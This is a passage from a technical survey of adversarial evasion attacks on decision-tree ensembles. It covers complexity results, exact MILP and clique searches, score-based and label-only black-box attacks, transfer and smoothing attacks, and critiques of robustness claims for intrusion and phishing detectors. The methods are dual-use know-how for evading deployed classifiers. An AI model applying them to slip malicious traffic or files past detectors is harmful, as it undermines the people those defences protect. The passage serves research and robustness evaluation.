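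### Choosing one leaf in each tree

An ensemble's output depends only on the leaf combination, the list of leaves that the input reaches, one per tree. There are finitely many leaf combinations, even though there are infinitely many possible inputs. An attacker can therefore search for a combination whose leaf values add up to the wrong class and whose boxes share at least one input within the budget.

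Chen and colleagues prove that checking pairs of boxes is enough to test the second property, which avoids examining every group. On a single feature, each box occupies an interval. If the interval with the highest lower end overlaps the interval with the lowest upper end, the stretch from that lower end to that upper end lies inside every other interval too. The same argument applies to each feature separately, so choosing a value from each feature's common stretch gives a point inside all the boxes. Checking pairs isn't enough for other shapes. For example, the three sides of a triangle meet in pairs at the corners but have no point in common. Oblique trees have the same problem because their tests combine several features, which gives their leaf regions slanted sides.

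Chen and colleagues use this fact to turn the attack into a graph problem. Each leaf whose box lies at least partly within the budget becomes a node, and an edge joins two nodes if their boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so no edge joins them. A clique is a set of nodes in which every two are joined. With $K$ trees, a clique of $K$ nodes contains exactly one leaf from each tree, and these cliques are the leaf combinations that an attacker can reach. An evasion exists if the leaf values in one of them add up to the wrong class. The attacker can find the smallest perturbation by repeating the search with different budgets, halving the remaining range each time.

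In the four-clause example, each tree has four leaves, so there are $4^4 = 256$ leaf combinations. If the budget allows every assignment, only 7 of the 256 form cliques, and 3 of the 7 make the prediction positive. Chen and colleagues find the cliques by adding one tree at a time. Their algorithm compares every leaf of tree 1 with every leaf of tree 2 and keeps the overlaps, which are also boxes. It then compares these boxes with the leaves of tree 3, and so on. If each tree in the example tests $a$ first, then $b$, then $c$, the list has 4 boxes after the first tree, 6 after the second, 7 after the third and 7 after the fourth. The search takes 68 comparisons. For larger ensembles the list can grow exponentially, but discarding impossible combinations early often avoids many comparisons.

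The method as Chen and colleagues describe it relies on L∞. The inputs within an L∞ budget form a box, so the rule about pairs covers that box as well. The inputs within an L2 budget form a ball, and the rule can fail. Suppose one leaf box requires feature 1 to rise by 1 and another requires feature 2 to rise by 1. With an L2 budget of 1.2, the attacker can reach either box, and the boxes overlap, but the nearest point of the overlap is 1.41 away. For norms other than L∞, the attacker therefore has to measure the distance to the region shared by all the leaf boxes in the combination.

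### How the cost depends on trees, leaves and features

Chen and colleagues bound the time for an exact answer under L∞ by

$$\min\{O(n^K),\ O((2Kn)^d)\}$$

for $K$ trees with at most $n$ leaves each and $d$ features. The term $n^K$ is the number of ways to pick one leaf from each tree. The other term comes from a theorem about graphs whose nodes represent $d$-dimensional boxes, which limits how many cliques such a graph can have. The next table gives the two terms for trees with 8 leaves, leaving out constant factors.

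| Trees | Features | $n^K$ | $(2Kn)^d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 32,768 | about $10^{95}$ |
| 100 | 2 | about $10^{90}$ | 2,560,000 |
| 100 | 50 | about $10^{90}$ | about $10^{160}$ |

An exact search is feasible with few trees or with few features, and the bound gives no useful guarantee when there are many of both. (A bound of $10^{90}$ doesn't mean that a search will take that long, since most leaf combinations are impossible.)

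The smallest evasion is easier to compute when there are few features. A hundred trees with 8 leaves each contain 700 threshold tests. With two features, the thresholds divide the plane into a grid, and if each feature has half of them, the grid has at most 351 × 351 = 123,201 cells. The ensemble's output is constant in each cell, so an attacker can try one point per cell. Each additional feature multiplies the number of cells.

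The number of trees, $K$, appears in the exponent of $n^K$, and there is probably no way to remove it. For majority votes over yes-or-no features, Ordyniak and colleagues prove that an algorithm running in time $g(K) \cdot s^{c}$ would contradict FPT ≠ W[1], a standard conjecture in complexity theory. Here $s$ is the size of the model, $g$ is any function, and $c$ is a constant that does not depend on $K$. Such an algorithm becomes possible when the number of trees and the number of leaves per tree are both small, however many features the trees use.

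Making the trees smaller without reducing their number doesn't remove the difficulty, because the clause trees in the 2016 proof have only four leaves each. Bassan and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from aggregating the trees, and that a few deep trees are computationally easier to analyse than many shallow ones. They also compare tree ensembles with ensembles of linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. For yes-or-no features, finding the fewest changes that flip the prediction takes polynomial time with any fixed number of trees, but is NP-complete with only two linear classifiers.

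A search is also manageable when the attacker can change only a few features. With 100 yes-or-no features and at most three changes, there are 166,750 sets of changes to try. If each feature instead has 20 thresholds, each changed feature can move to 20 other intervals, and the total rises to about 1.3 billion. An ordinary computer can still check that many for a small model.

### Opposite responses to one feature are cheap to resolve

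The conflicts over single features that make the 3-SAT ensemble difficult do not make every ensemble hard to attack exactly. An ensemble of decision stumps can contain thousands of trees that respond to the same feature in opposite ways, yet *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* gives a feature-by-feature method that finds the exact worst case under L∞ in $O(T \log T)$ steps for $T$ stumps, or roughly 10,000 steps for 1,000 stumps.

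The logical version of a stump is a clause with a single variable. A formula made of such clauses is easy to check because it is satisfiable unless some variable appears both plain and negated. Clauses with several variables give the attacker a choice. Tree 2 in the example outputs +1 if $a$ is false, $b$ is true, or $c$ is true. Each choice affects the other trees that test the same features, so the attacker cannot set the features one at a time.

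Wang and colleagues note that the problem is already hard for trees with two levels of tests. An attacker rarely has to flip every tree, only enough of them to change the ensemble's vote. The problem therefore resembles deciding whether at least a given number of two-variable clauses can be true together, which is NP-complete, even though deciding whether all of them can be true together is easy.

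### Hardness from a shared budget

Finding an exact attack can be hard even without conflicts. For example, three stumps might each test a different feature, with scores that add up to a margin of 9.

| Feature | Distance to the threshold | Drop in the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |

Under L∞ only the largest change counts against the attacker's budget, so a budget of 6 is enough to cross all three thresholds, and a budget of 5 is enough to cross those of features 2 and 3, which flips the prediction. Under L1 the distances add up. Suppose the budget is 10. Feature 1 gives the largest drop in score per unit of change, but crossing its threshold lowers the score by only 7 and leaves a budget of 4, which is too little for either of the other features. Changing features 2 and 3 instead uses exactly 10 and lowers the score by 10, which flips the prediction. Taking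 the most efficient change first therefore doesn't always lead to the best attack.

This is the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. The distances correspond to the weights, the drops in score to the values, and the budget to the weight limit. Wang and colleagues proved in 2020 that every knapsack problem can be translated this way into an attack on an ensemble of stumps that each use a different feature. Finding an exact attack is therefore NP-complete for stumps under L1, L2 and every other $L_p$ norm with finite $p$ above zero. Under L2, the squares of the distances are added instead, but the proof is otherwise the same.

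L0 also gives the attacker a shared budget, but every changed feature uses exactly 1 unit of it, however far the feature moves. Knapsack problems are hard because weights and values both vary, so this one is easier because all the weights are equal. Wang and colleagues compute the largest drop in score that each feature can produce, sort the features from largest drop to smallest, and take as many from the top as the budget allows. If the possible drops are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 and the margin is 1.3, the attacker needs two features.

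Equal values have the same effect as equal weights. When a large-spread ensemble uses majority voting, attacks on different trees don't conflict and flipping any tree's vote has the same value, so the attacker only has to pick the flips that need the smallest perturbations. In 2023, Calzavara and colleagues showed that this solves the problem in polynomial time for every norm. For large-spread boosted ensembles, Calzavara and colleagues proved in 2024 that finding an exact answer takes linear time under L∞ but is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, under L1 and L2. The trees in boosted ensembles have unequal scores, so both values and weights vary again.

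The proof starts from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given list of positive whole numbers add up to a target $G$. Each number $s_i$ becomes a stump with its own feature. The stump outputs $s_i$ if the feature is above $s_i$ and 0 otherwise. The prediction changes when the sum of the outputs reaches $G$, and the attacker can move the input by an L1 distance of at most $G$. Every feature starts at $1/(m+1)$, where $m$ is how many numbers are in the list. Starting slightly above zero lets the attacker cross a set of thresholds that add up to exactly $G$, but not a set that adds up to $G+1$ or more. Sets that add up to less than $G$ don't change the prediction, so an attack exists exactly when some of the numbers add up to $G$. With the numbers 3, 5 and 6, a target of 8 allows an attack, because crossing the thresholds at 3 and 5 takes a distance of 7.5. A target of 10 doesn't,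 because 3 and 6 produce only 9, and crossing 5 and 6 takes a distance of 10.5.

The 2024 theorem also includes a hardness result for L0, but that part looks doubtful. The proof creates $s_i$ features for each number $s_i$, so a seven-digit number can require millions of features, and the translation doesn't run in polynomial time. Calzavara and colleagues also give an algorithm for L0 whose running time grows with the size of the model and the budget. Since an L0 budget never needs to exceed the number of features the trees test, this algorithm appears to be polynomial.

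The table below collects the results for exact attacks.

| Ensemble | L∞ | L0 | L1 and L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | linear | linear | linear |
| Stumps with scores | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Large-spread, majority vote | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Large-spread, boosted | linear | apparently polynomial | NP-hard |
| Any ensemble | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

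Knapsack-type hardness is the less serious of the two in practice, because it depends on how precisely the attacker has to measure distances. The 2024 algorithm of Calzavara and colleagues divides the budget into small steps and fills in a table with one row per tree and one column per step. Each entry records the largest total gain available from the trees so far using that much of the budget. With an L1 budget of 10 in steps of 0.001, the table has about 10,000 columns, and filling it in for 100 trees with 8 leaves each takes around 8 million operations. The running time grows exponentially only with the number of digits in the distances. Rounding the distances down and the budget up keeps the table small, and the algorithm still never misses an attack, though it may occasionally report one where none exists. Rounding doesn't help in the same way with the 3-SAT ensemble, because every threshold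 there is already 0.5.

### From NP-completeness to security

A model can be easy to evade even when the smallest evasion is hard to compute. In the paper that contains the hardness proof, Kantchelian and colleagues wrote that ensembles trained by common methods may be "practically easy to evade", and their experiments on handwritten digits found that they were.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. It implies that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves the problem for every possible ensemble, including those built from difficult logical formulas. A spam filter trained on messages isn't built that way, and the proof gives no reason to think it resembles an ensemble that is. Cryptographers face the same gap because they need problems that are hard for randomly drawn keys, and the existence of some hard cases doesn't guarantee that. Nobody has shown that training algorithms produce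 ensembles that are hard to attack on typical inputs. The theorem also describes how running time grows with model size, whereas an attacker faces one model of fixed size.

An attacker doesn't need the smallest change that works. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) observes that fixing the maximum size of the change turns the search for an optimum into a search for any adequate change, which is potentially much easier. In the worst case it is only slightly easier, because anyone who can decide whether an attack exists within a given limit can find the minimal perturbation by trying a modest number of limits, and the 3-SAT proof shows that finding any positive input is hard. On a trained model it can be much easier. If the minimal perturbation is 0.02 and the limit is 0.1, there may be many adequate changes, and the attacker can stop at the first one, whereas proving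 that 0.02 is the minimum requires ruling out every smaller change.

For the same reason, the hardness result is a bigger obstacle for defenders than for attackers. An attacker can confirm a successful attack by running the altered input through the trees, but there is no known proof of comparable length that no attack exists. To report exact adversarial accuracy, a defender has to determine whether an attack exists for every test input, including the hardest, while a spammer who fails with one message can try another. Calzavara and colleagues noted in 2023 that exact verification of ordinary ensembles doesn't always finish within reasonable limits of time and memory, which leaves researchers with estimates.

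The difficulty of searching an ensemble can vary independently of the size of the change needed to fool it. If the threshold on the extra feature $z$ in the 3-SAT ensemble is lowered from 100 to 0.01, a change of just over 0.01 flips the prediction, and anyone can find it by reading the first test of any tree. Deciding whether an attack exists that leaves $z$ unchanged is still as hard as before. A single tree that tests one feature, with its threshold 1,000 units from the input, takes almost no time to analyse, but evading it requires a very large change. The large-spread voting ensembles of 2023 are a similar case in practice. Calzavara and colleagues found them much faster to verify than ordinary ensembles and more robust to evasion, though with somewhat lower ordinary accuracy.

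## Attacks that use gradients or only the model's outputs

Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each feature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every feature by the full L∞ budget in the direction that increases the model's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this in many smaller steps and pulls the input back whenever a step exceeds the budget. Both methods need a gradient to choose their first step, and a tree ensemble has no useful one.

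### Why the gradient is zero

In a region where one leaf box from each tree overlaps, every tree's output is constant, so their sum is constant and its gradient is zero. At the edges of these regions, the output jumps and the gradient is undefined. The edges take up no volume, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, although *Boundary on the Table* (2025) describes a random forest's gradient as "undefined almost everywhere". The difference matters because a zero gradient doesn't make the software report an error. FGSM adds the budget times the sign of the gradient, so it returns the original input, and a careless evaluator would record perfect robustness.

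The zero gradient doesn't come from combining trees, nor is it evidence that the boundary is far away. The toy spam filter has a zero gradient inside all four of its leaf boxes, yet the exact procedure finds its smallest evasion by measuring two distances.

Adding trees adds thresholds, which divide the feature space into smaller regions. A tree with 7 tests on one feature divides it into at most 8 intervals, while 100 such trees divide it into as many as 701. The boundary between the classes becomes a jagged surface of flat faces, each at a right angle to one feature axis. If most trees respond to a feature in the same direction, the ensemble's output changes in many small steps that approximate a slope, which an attacker can estimate by comparing the outputs at two points a few steps apart. This comparison can give the wrong slope or none when trees respond in opposite directions, because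 the output then goes up and down between steps.

### Estimating slopes from scores

ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, estimates the gradient from the model's scores. For each feature $j$ it computes

$$\hat g_j = \frac{L(x+h e_j)-L(x-h e_j)}{2h},$$

where $L$ measures the model's error, $h$ is the width of the probe, and $e_j$ changes feature $j$ alone. The attack then moves each feature in the direction that increases the error.

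The three-tree scoring example shows how this can go wrong. The sum was 0.9 at the starting value 11, −1.0 up to 10, and 0.4 between 12 and 17. With a probe of 0.1, the sum is 0.9 on both sides, so the estimated slope is zero. With a probe of 1.5, the sum is 0.4 above and −1.0 below, so the estimate correctly points down. But some versions of ZOO save queries by probing only upwards. The sum then falls from 0.9 to 0.4, so they move up, away from the evasion at 10. In the voting version of the example, even the two-sided probe fails, because the conflicting trees cancel out and the sum of the votes is 1 on both sides.

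Such cancellation can affect every feature at once, no matter how wide the probe is. In the four-clause ensemble from the hardness proof, an attacker might start with all three variables false. Changing any one of them leaves the score at −1, so every estimated slope is zero, even though changing any two raises the score to 4.

### Random search on scores

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) divides score-based attacks into those that estimate gradients and those that search at random. In a random search, the attacker proposes a change and keeps it if the score of the correct class falls, a rule that *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) also gives. Square Attack, a widely used random search, starts with large changes to many features together and then makes increasingly local ones. On images these changes fill square patches, but a square has no particular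 meaning in a table of network features.

Flat regions are less of a problem for random search because a large jump usually lands outside them. On the four-clause ensemble, an attacker who sets each variable to true or false by coin toss succeeds half the time. In a formula with hundreds of variables and few satisfying assignments, guessing would almost never work.

Conflicts between trees can still trap a search that accepts only improvements. In the scoring example, a jump from 11 to 13 lowers the sum from 0.9 to 0.4, so the attacker keeps it. From 13, jumps of up to 2 in either direction give a sum of 0.4 or 0.9, so none is an improvement. The evasion at 10 is now 3 away instead of 1. Larger jumps or a fresh start would solve the problem but would take more queries.

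In 2016, Xu, Qi and Evans used a score-guided genetic search against PDFrate, a random forest that detects malicious PDF files. The search inserted, deleted and swapped parts of a malicious file, ran each variant in a sandbox to check that it was still harmful, and built further variants from the most promising ones. It found an evasive version of each of the 500 files in the study, which took several days of computing. The attacker could add any amount of material to a file, so this result isn't comparable with those of attacks limited to small changes, such as the black-box search that Zaro's forest withstood.

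### Following the boundary from labels alone

Some systems return only the predicted label. If an attacker has to flip 21 trees to reverse a vote, flipping 20 of them gives no sign of progress. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, got around this by measuring the distance to the boundary in a chosen direction $\theta$:

$$g(\theta)=\min\{\lambda>0 : c(x+\lambda\,\theta/\|\theta\|)\neq c(x)\}.$$

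The label jumps from one class to another, but this distance usually changes gradually as the direction turns. The attack has four steps.

1. Choose a direction, for instance towards an input of another class, and query points at regular intervals until the label changes.
2. Halve the last interval repeatedly to locate the boundary.
3. Tilt the direction slightly at random and measure the distance again. Cheng and colleagues average the results of 20 such tilts.
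4. Turn towards the directions with shorter distances, and repeat from step 3.

Their proof that the search converges assumes that $g$ is continuous. A tree ensemble can break this assumption when opposing trees create a small, isolated region of the wrong class. As the direction turns past the corner of that region, the distance jumps to that of the next wrong-class region behind it. The first step can also miss such a region if its queries land on either side of it.

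In 2018, Cheng and colleagues used this method to show that boosted trees trained with LightGBM, a gradient-boosting library, were vulnerable. On HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset, the average L2 size of the successful changes fell from 0.35 after about 4,200 queries to 0.17 after 29,600. On handwritten digits, it fell from 0.61 after 5,100 queries to 0.56 after 11,900, and then only to 0.55 after 32,200. The same attack on a neural network for digits needed an average change of 1.01 after 126,000 queries. If both models used the same pixel scale, the boosted ensemble was easier to fool despite having no usable gradient. The averages for the boosted trees probably still overstate their robustness. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) found smaller changes than label-only attacks did, using the trees' structure.

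*Symmetry Defense Against XGBoost Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2023) also considers two later label-only attacks on boosted trees, SignOPT and HopSkipJump. SignOPT saves queries by checking only whether the decision boundary is nearer in a tilted direction, without measuring how much nearer. This takes one query at the current distance, since a wrong label there means the boundary is nearer.

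HopSkipJump starts from an input of the wrong class and uses binary search between it and the original to find the boundary. It then samples nearby points, uses their labels to estimate which way the boundary faces, steps further into the wrong class, and repeats the search. On a flat face of a tree ensemble's boundary, the samples identify only the one feature whose threshold forms that face. The step must also stay within the wrong class. If that class occupies only a strip where a feature is between 10 and 12, any step longer than 2 along that feature leaves it, so the attack must take small steps where opposing trees create narrow regions.

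### Borrowing gradients from another model

An attacker can also train a substitute model that has a useful gradient, attack it with FGSM or PGD, and submit the altered inputs to the trees. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) measured how well such attacks carry over between types of model on handwritten digits. A single decision tree misclassified at least 47% of the altered images whichever model the attack had targeted, and 87% when the target was a logistic regression. A majority vote of five different types of model, including one tree, misclassified up to 44%, but this doesn't show how a forest would have behaved.

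Later work tested forests directly. *Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that, for loan applications on which a neural network and a 100-tree forest had agreed, 86.1% of the changes that flipped the network's decision also flipped the forest's. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) took digits altered to fool one neural network and tested them on 100 random forests. It concluded that success against a known set of models doesn't predict success against an unknown one, so an attacker can't reliably test the attack on other models beforehand.

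In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) used FGSM on a neural network to alter records of network traffic by 0.01 standard deviations per feature. The neural network's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 95.5%, while a random forest's fell from 99.98% to 26.8%. Allowing changes ten times as large barely affected the forest's accuracy.

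This result calls for caution because a model that labelled every flow benign would have scored about the same as the forest under attack, since benign traffic makes up 26.9% of the test set. The features also included a flow identifier and a timestamp. A forest can reach near-perfect accuracy by learning when each simulated attack took place, and a tiny relative change to the timestamp may then move a flow into a different time window. The experiment used one dataset and didn't test the forest without these features.

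A transferred attack also does not account for conflicts between trees. The substitute's smooth surface is unlikely to reproduce a narrow strip where conflicting trees cause the ensemble to misclassify inputs, and FGSM can overshoot the strip because it always uses the full perturbation budget. Without querying the ensemble, the attacker gets no feedback to correct these errors.

### Smoothing the trees

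An attacker who can read the trees can build the substitute from the ensemble itself. Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, replaced each hard test with a gradual one. Instead of sending an input down one branch, a test of feature $j$ against the threshold $\eta$ sends a share

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{x_j-\eta}{\tau s_j}\right)$$

down the branch for high values and the rest down the other. Here $s_j$ is the feature's standard deviation and $\tau$ is the temperature, which sets how gradual the test is. Each tree then outputs a weighted average of its leaves, which has a gradient everywhere. The attacker follows this gradient and checks the result on the original ensemble.

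The slope of the smoothed sum depends on both the distance to each threshold and the size of the jump there. In the scoring example at 11, the thresholds at 10 and 12 are equally close, but the sum changes by 1.9 at the first and by only 0.5 at the second. With $\tau s_j = 1$, the slope is 0.27, so the attack correctly moves down. In the voting example, the jumps at 10 and 12 are equal and opposite, so their slopes cancel, leaving only a slope of about −0.005 from the distant threshold at 17. This slope has the right sign, but it is roughly 80 times weaker than that of tree 1 alone, so the attack starts with tiny steps.

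Castiglione and colleagues saw searches get stuck on such near-flat stretches, so they added random noise to one feature at a time to free them. On a German credit dataset, this lowered accuracy under attack from 42.5% to 36.3% for a boosted ensemble and from 45.8% to 44.3% for a forest. Both differences are within the variation between test folds.

Too much smoothing erases the conflicts that an attacker might exploit. In the earlier example, the sum was −1.5 between 10 and 12 and was not negative anywhere else. With $\tau s_j = 1$ the smoothed sum still falls to −0.42, but with $\tau s_j = 5$ its minimum is +0.30, so the evasion disappears from the smoothed sum. Too little smoothing brings back the zero gradient. The best temperature varied between 0.026 and 0.105 across the three datasets, so the attacker has to tune it for each one.

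The next table gives the accuracy that remained under attack in 2022 experiments, at the smallest budget tested. The forests had 100 trees of depth 4. GenAttack is a genetic search that uses only the model's output scores.

| Dataset | Ensemble | No attack | Random changes | Smoothed trees | GenAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Forest | 71.9% | 70.5% | 44.8% | 42.9% |
| German credit | XGBoost | 75.3% | 72.9% | 42.3% | 25.4% |
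| Adult salary | Forest | 77.6% | 43.7% | 7.1% | 7.6% |
| Adult salary | XGBoost | 85.3% | 44.7% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Breast cancer | Forest | 95.4% | 89.9% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| Breast cancer | XGBoost | 96.0% | 84.5% | 7.6% | 7.4% |

Smoothing was usually about as effective as GenAttack and much faster, taking 3.2 seconds on the salary forest compared with 1,084 for GenAttack. On the boosted credit model, though, smoothing missed evasions for at least 17% of the inputs. The budget was also generous, because a feature could move by 20 percentile points in either direction. A median salary could therefore become any salary between the 30th and 70th percentiles.

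### Three black-box attacks on the same ensembles

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, July 2026) compared ZOO, Square Attack and HopSkipJump on random forests and XGBoost models. One of its datasets describes phishing and legitimate web pages with 48 features. The other three contain network traffic: UNSW-NB15 with 43 features, NF-ToN-IoT with 10, and HIKARI-2021, which covers encrypted connections, with 83. Each ensemble had 100 or 200 trees. The attacks could change every feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations.

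Their robustness index is the average accuracy as the budget grows from zero to this maximum:

$$\mathrm{RI}=\frac{1}{0.3}\int_0^{0.3}\text{accuracy}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon.$$

If accuracy fell in a straight line from 98% to zero, the index would be 0.49. The index is therefore usually higher than the accuracy at the largest budget.

| Dataset | Ensemble | Accuracy without attack | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJump |
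|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
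| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

Square Attack showed that XGBoost was vulnerable, although ZOO made it look almost immune on three of the four datasets. A lack of queries doesn't explain ZOO's failure, since on the phishing data it used 980 per input at each budget, compared with 150 for Square Attack. Over five runs with different random seeds, the average gap between the two attacks on XGBoost was 0.53 to 0.58 on every dataset.

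Rajhans and Khawarev attribute the failure to XGBoost's flat regions. On the phishing data, the index stayed the same when they let ZOO probe more features or take up to 200 steps. But a random forest's output also consists of flat regions, and ZOO did better against it on all four datasets. A likely reason is the number of thresholds. On the phishing data, each of the forest's trees could be 12 levels deep and contain up to 4,095 tests, compared with 63 for XGBoost's six-level trees, so a probe of the same width would usually cross more thresholds in the forest. The two experiments didn't vary the probe's width, so they don't establish that slope estimation has to fail on boosted trees.

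ZOO's changes to the inputs crossed some of XGBoost's thresholds. They altered the model's SHAP explanations, which divide a prediction among the features, and the explanations used here can change only when an input crosses a threshold. The resulting changes in the trees' outputs were therefore either too small to change the prediction or cancelled one another. The study doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

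Neither model was consistently more robust under Square Attack. The forest was much more robust than XGBoost on the phishing data, but less robust on UNSW-NB15, and the two were close on the other datasets. The phishing gap may be due more to the position of the thresholds than to how the trees combine, as with the mostly black or white pixels of the digits 2 and 6. Many of the phishing features take only two or three values, and for a feature that is always 0 or 1, a change of 0.3 standard deviations is at most 0.15.

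HopSkipJump was nearly as strong as Square Attack on the dataset with 10 features but much weaker against XGBoost on the one with 83. It had only 8 rounds of 20 samples each, which is few for finding a direction among 83 features. Rajhans and Khawarev tested it on 120 inputs and the other attacks on 300. All the attacks could produce impossible records, such as ones whose byte counts don't match their packet counts, so the figures may understate robustness against real traffic. Any evasion that an attack missed has the opposite effect.

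Rajhans and Khawarev then retrained the models on data that included inputs altered by Square Attack, equal in number to a quarter of the original training set. The phishing models started from slightly different values this time, 0.769 for the forest and 0.372 for XGBoost. Retraining raised XGBoost to 0.755 and lowered its ordinary accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, but the forest fell to 0.720. On UNSW-NB15, the forest rose from 0.184 to 0.340 and XGBoost gained 0.075. The large gain on the phishing data was measured against the same attack that supplied the training examples, and a stronger attack might find evasions that this one missed.

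### Whether uninformative gradients mean robustness

Two papers from June 2026 drew opposite conclusions about the abrupt steps in a tree ensemble's output. Raj and colleagues blamed the steps for the collapse of their random forest, while Zaman and Shahzad (2026), in *SHIELD-IDS*, treated them as a protection. Zaman and Shahzad added XGBoost and LightGBM to a group of intrusion detectors, arguing that gradient-based attack directions are "largely uninformative" against such models.

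That claim about gradients is correct, but it describes one way of searching for an evasion, not how far away the nearest one is. The XGBoost model's 98% average accuracy under ZOO reflected a weak attack, since the same trees kept only 36% under Square Attack with the same budgets.

Zaman and Shahzad's experiments don't test the claim either. They attacked a neural network with FGSM and a random forest with ZOO, but never attacked the boosted models directly. On one dataset, their full defence, which screens and smooths the inputs before six models vote, classified 84.5% of the inputs correctly under attack, compared with 72.0% for the undefended neural network. But an undefended support vector machine scored 86.5%. A model that gave every input the same label would match the support vector machine's accuracy, precision (0.7482) and F1 score (0.8024) if 86.5% of the inputs had that label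 and the scores were averages weighted by class size. In that case, it would also be two percentage points more accurate than the full defence.

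## Attacks that read the trees

An attacker who can read the trees doesn't need to estimate slopes, because the thresholds show where each tree's output changes and the leaf values show by how much. The attacker still has to find a single input that combines enough of these changes, and some of them require incompatible values of the same feature. Four attacks from 2016 to 2020 handle these conflicts in different ways and vary enormously in speed.

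### Encoding the trees as constraints

Kantchelian and colleagues published an exact attack alongside their proof of NP-completeness. They translated the ensemble into a mixed-integer linear program, the same kind of constraint system that Vikriti later used to find glitches, and ran a general-purpose solver to search for the smallest change that satisfies all the constraints.

Their example is a single tree with two features, $x_0$ and $x_1$.

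| Leaf | Leaf box | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_0$ below 1 | −2 |
| 2 | $x_0$ at least 1 but below 2 | 1 |
| 3 | $x_0$ at least 2, $x_1$ below 1 | −1 |
| 4 | $x_0$ at least 2, $x_1$ at least 1 | 2 |

The input $x_0 = 0$, $x_1 = 3$ reaches leaf 1, so the output is −2. The attacker wants an output of at least 0.

The program has one variable for each test and one for each leaf. Each test variable is 1 if its test is true and 0 otherwise. The variable $p_0$ stands for "$x_0$ is below 2", $p_1$ for "$x_0$ is below 1", and $p_2$ for "$x_1$ is below 1". Each leaf variable, $l_1$ to $l_4$, is 1 if the input reaches its leaf and 0 otherwise. Five groups of constraints connect these variables.

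- $p_1 \le p_0$, because a value below 1 is also below 2.
- $l_1+l_2+l_3+l_4=1$, because the input reaches exactly one leaf.
- $l_1+l_2=p_0=1-(l_3+l_4)$, because the test at the root decides between the first two leaves and the last two.
- $l_1\le p_1\le 1-l_2$ and $l_3\le p_2\le 1-l_4$, which do the same for the two lower tests.
- $-2l_1+l_2-l_3+2l_4\ge 0$, which requires the output to change class.

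For the L2 norm, the solver minimises the squared distance, which here equals $4-3p_0-p_1+4p_2$. At the original input, $p_0$ and $p_1$ are 1 and $p_2$ is 0, so the cost is 0. Raising $x_0$ to 1 turns $p_1$ to 0 and leads to leaf 2, at a cost of 1. Leaf 4 costs 4, because $x_0$ has to rise to 2. Leaf 3 costs 8 and still gives a negative output. The minimal perturbation is therefore 1. (The caption of the original figure gives leaf 3 an output of 1 instead of −1, but the answer is the same either way.)

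Changing the norm changes only the objective. For L0, the objective is $1-p_1+p_2$, which counts the altered features. For L∞, the solver minimises one extra variable that must be at least as large as the change in every feature.

Each tree in an ensemble has its own leaf constraints, but identical tests in different trees share one variable. The program also orders all the tests on a feature by threshold, whichever trees they come from, which rules out attacks that require incompatible values of that feature. In the earlier example of three voting trees, the thresholds were 10, 12 and 17 and the input was 11. Let $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ be 1 when the value is at most 10, 12 and 17 respectively, and 0 otherwise. Tree 1 votes − when $q_1=1$, and tree 2 votes − when $q_2=0$, but $q_1\le q_2$ forbids that combination. Without this constraint, the solver would return an evasion of L1 size 2 that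 lowers the feature by 1 and raises it by 1 at the same time.

The solver starts by letting the test variables take fractional values, which leaves an ordinary linear program that it can solve quickly. For the three voting trees, the program is

$$\min\ 6+q_1-q_2-5q_3 \quad\text{subject to}\quad q_1\le q_2\le q_3,\quad q_2+q_3-q_1\le \tfrac12.$$

Its fractional solution has $q_3=\tfrac12$ and an objective value of 3.5, so no evasion can be smaller than 3.5. The solver then tries both integer values of $q_3$. Setting $q_3=1$ leaves no solution, while setting $q_3=0$ forces the other two variables to 0 and gives an objective value of 6, the true minimal perturbation. Two cases were enough here, but a large ensemble can require an enormous number. On a boosted model of 1,000 trees that Kantchelian and colleagues had trained to resist evasion, the solver had not finished after a day on a six-core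 machine.

Constraints can also keep the altered input realistic. If three yes-or-no features record whether a connection uses TCP, UDP or ICMP, an additional equation can require exactly one of them to be true.

### Changing the best single feature

Kantchelian and colleagues added a greedy L0 attack for cases where the solver is too slow. At each step, it changes the single feature that moves the ensemble's score furthest towards the wrong class, and it stops when the prediction flips.

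Finding the best change by trial and error is slow. A boosted model with 1,000 trees of depth 4 can contain 15,000 thresholds. Trying a value on the other side of each threshold, and running every trial input through all the trees, takes about 60 million threshold tests per step. Kantchelian and colleagues replaced this search with a procedure they called symbolic prediction.

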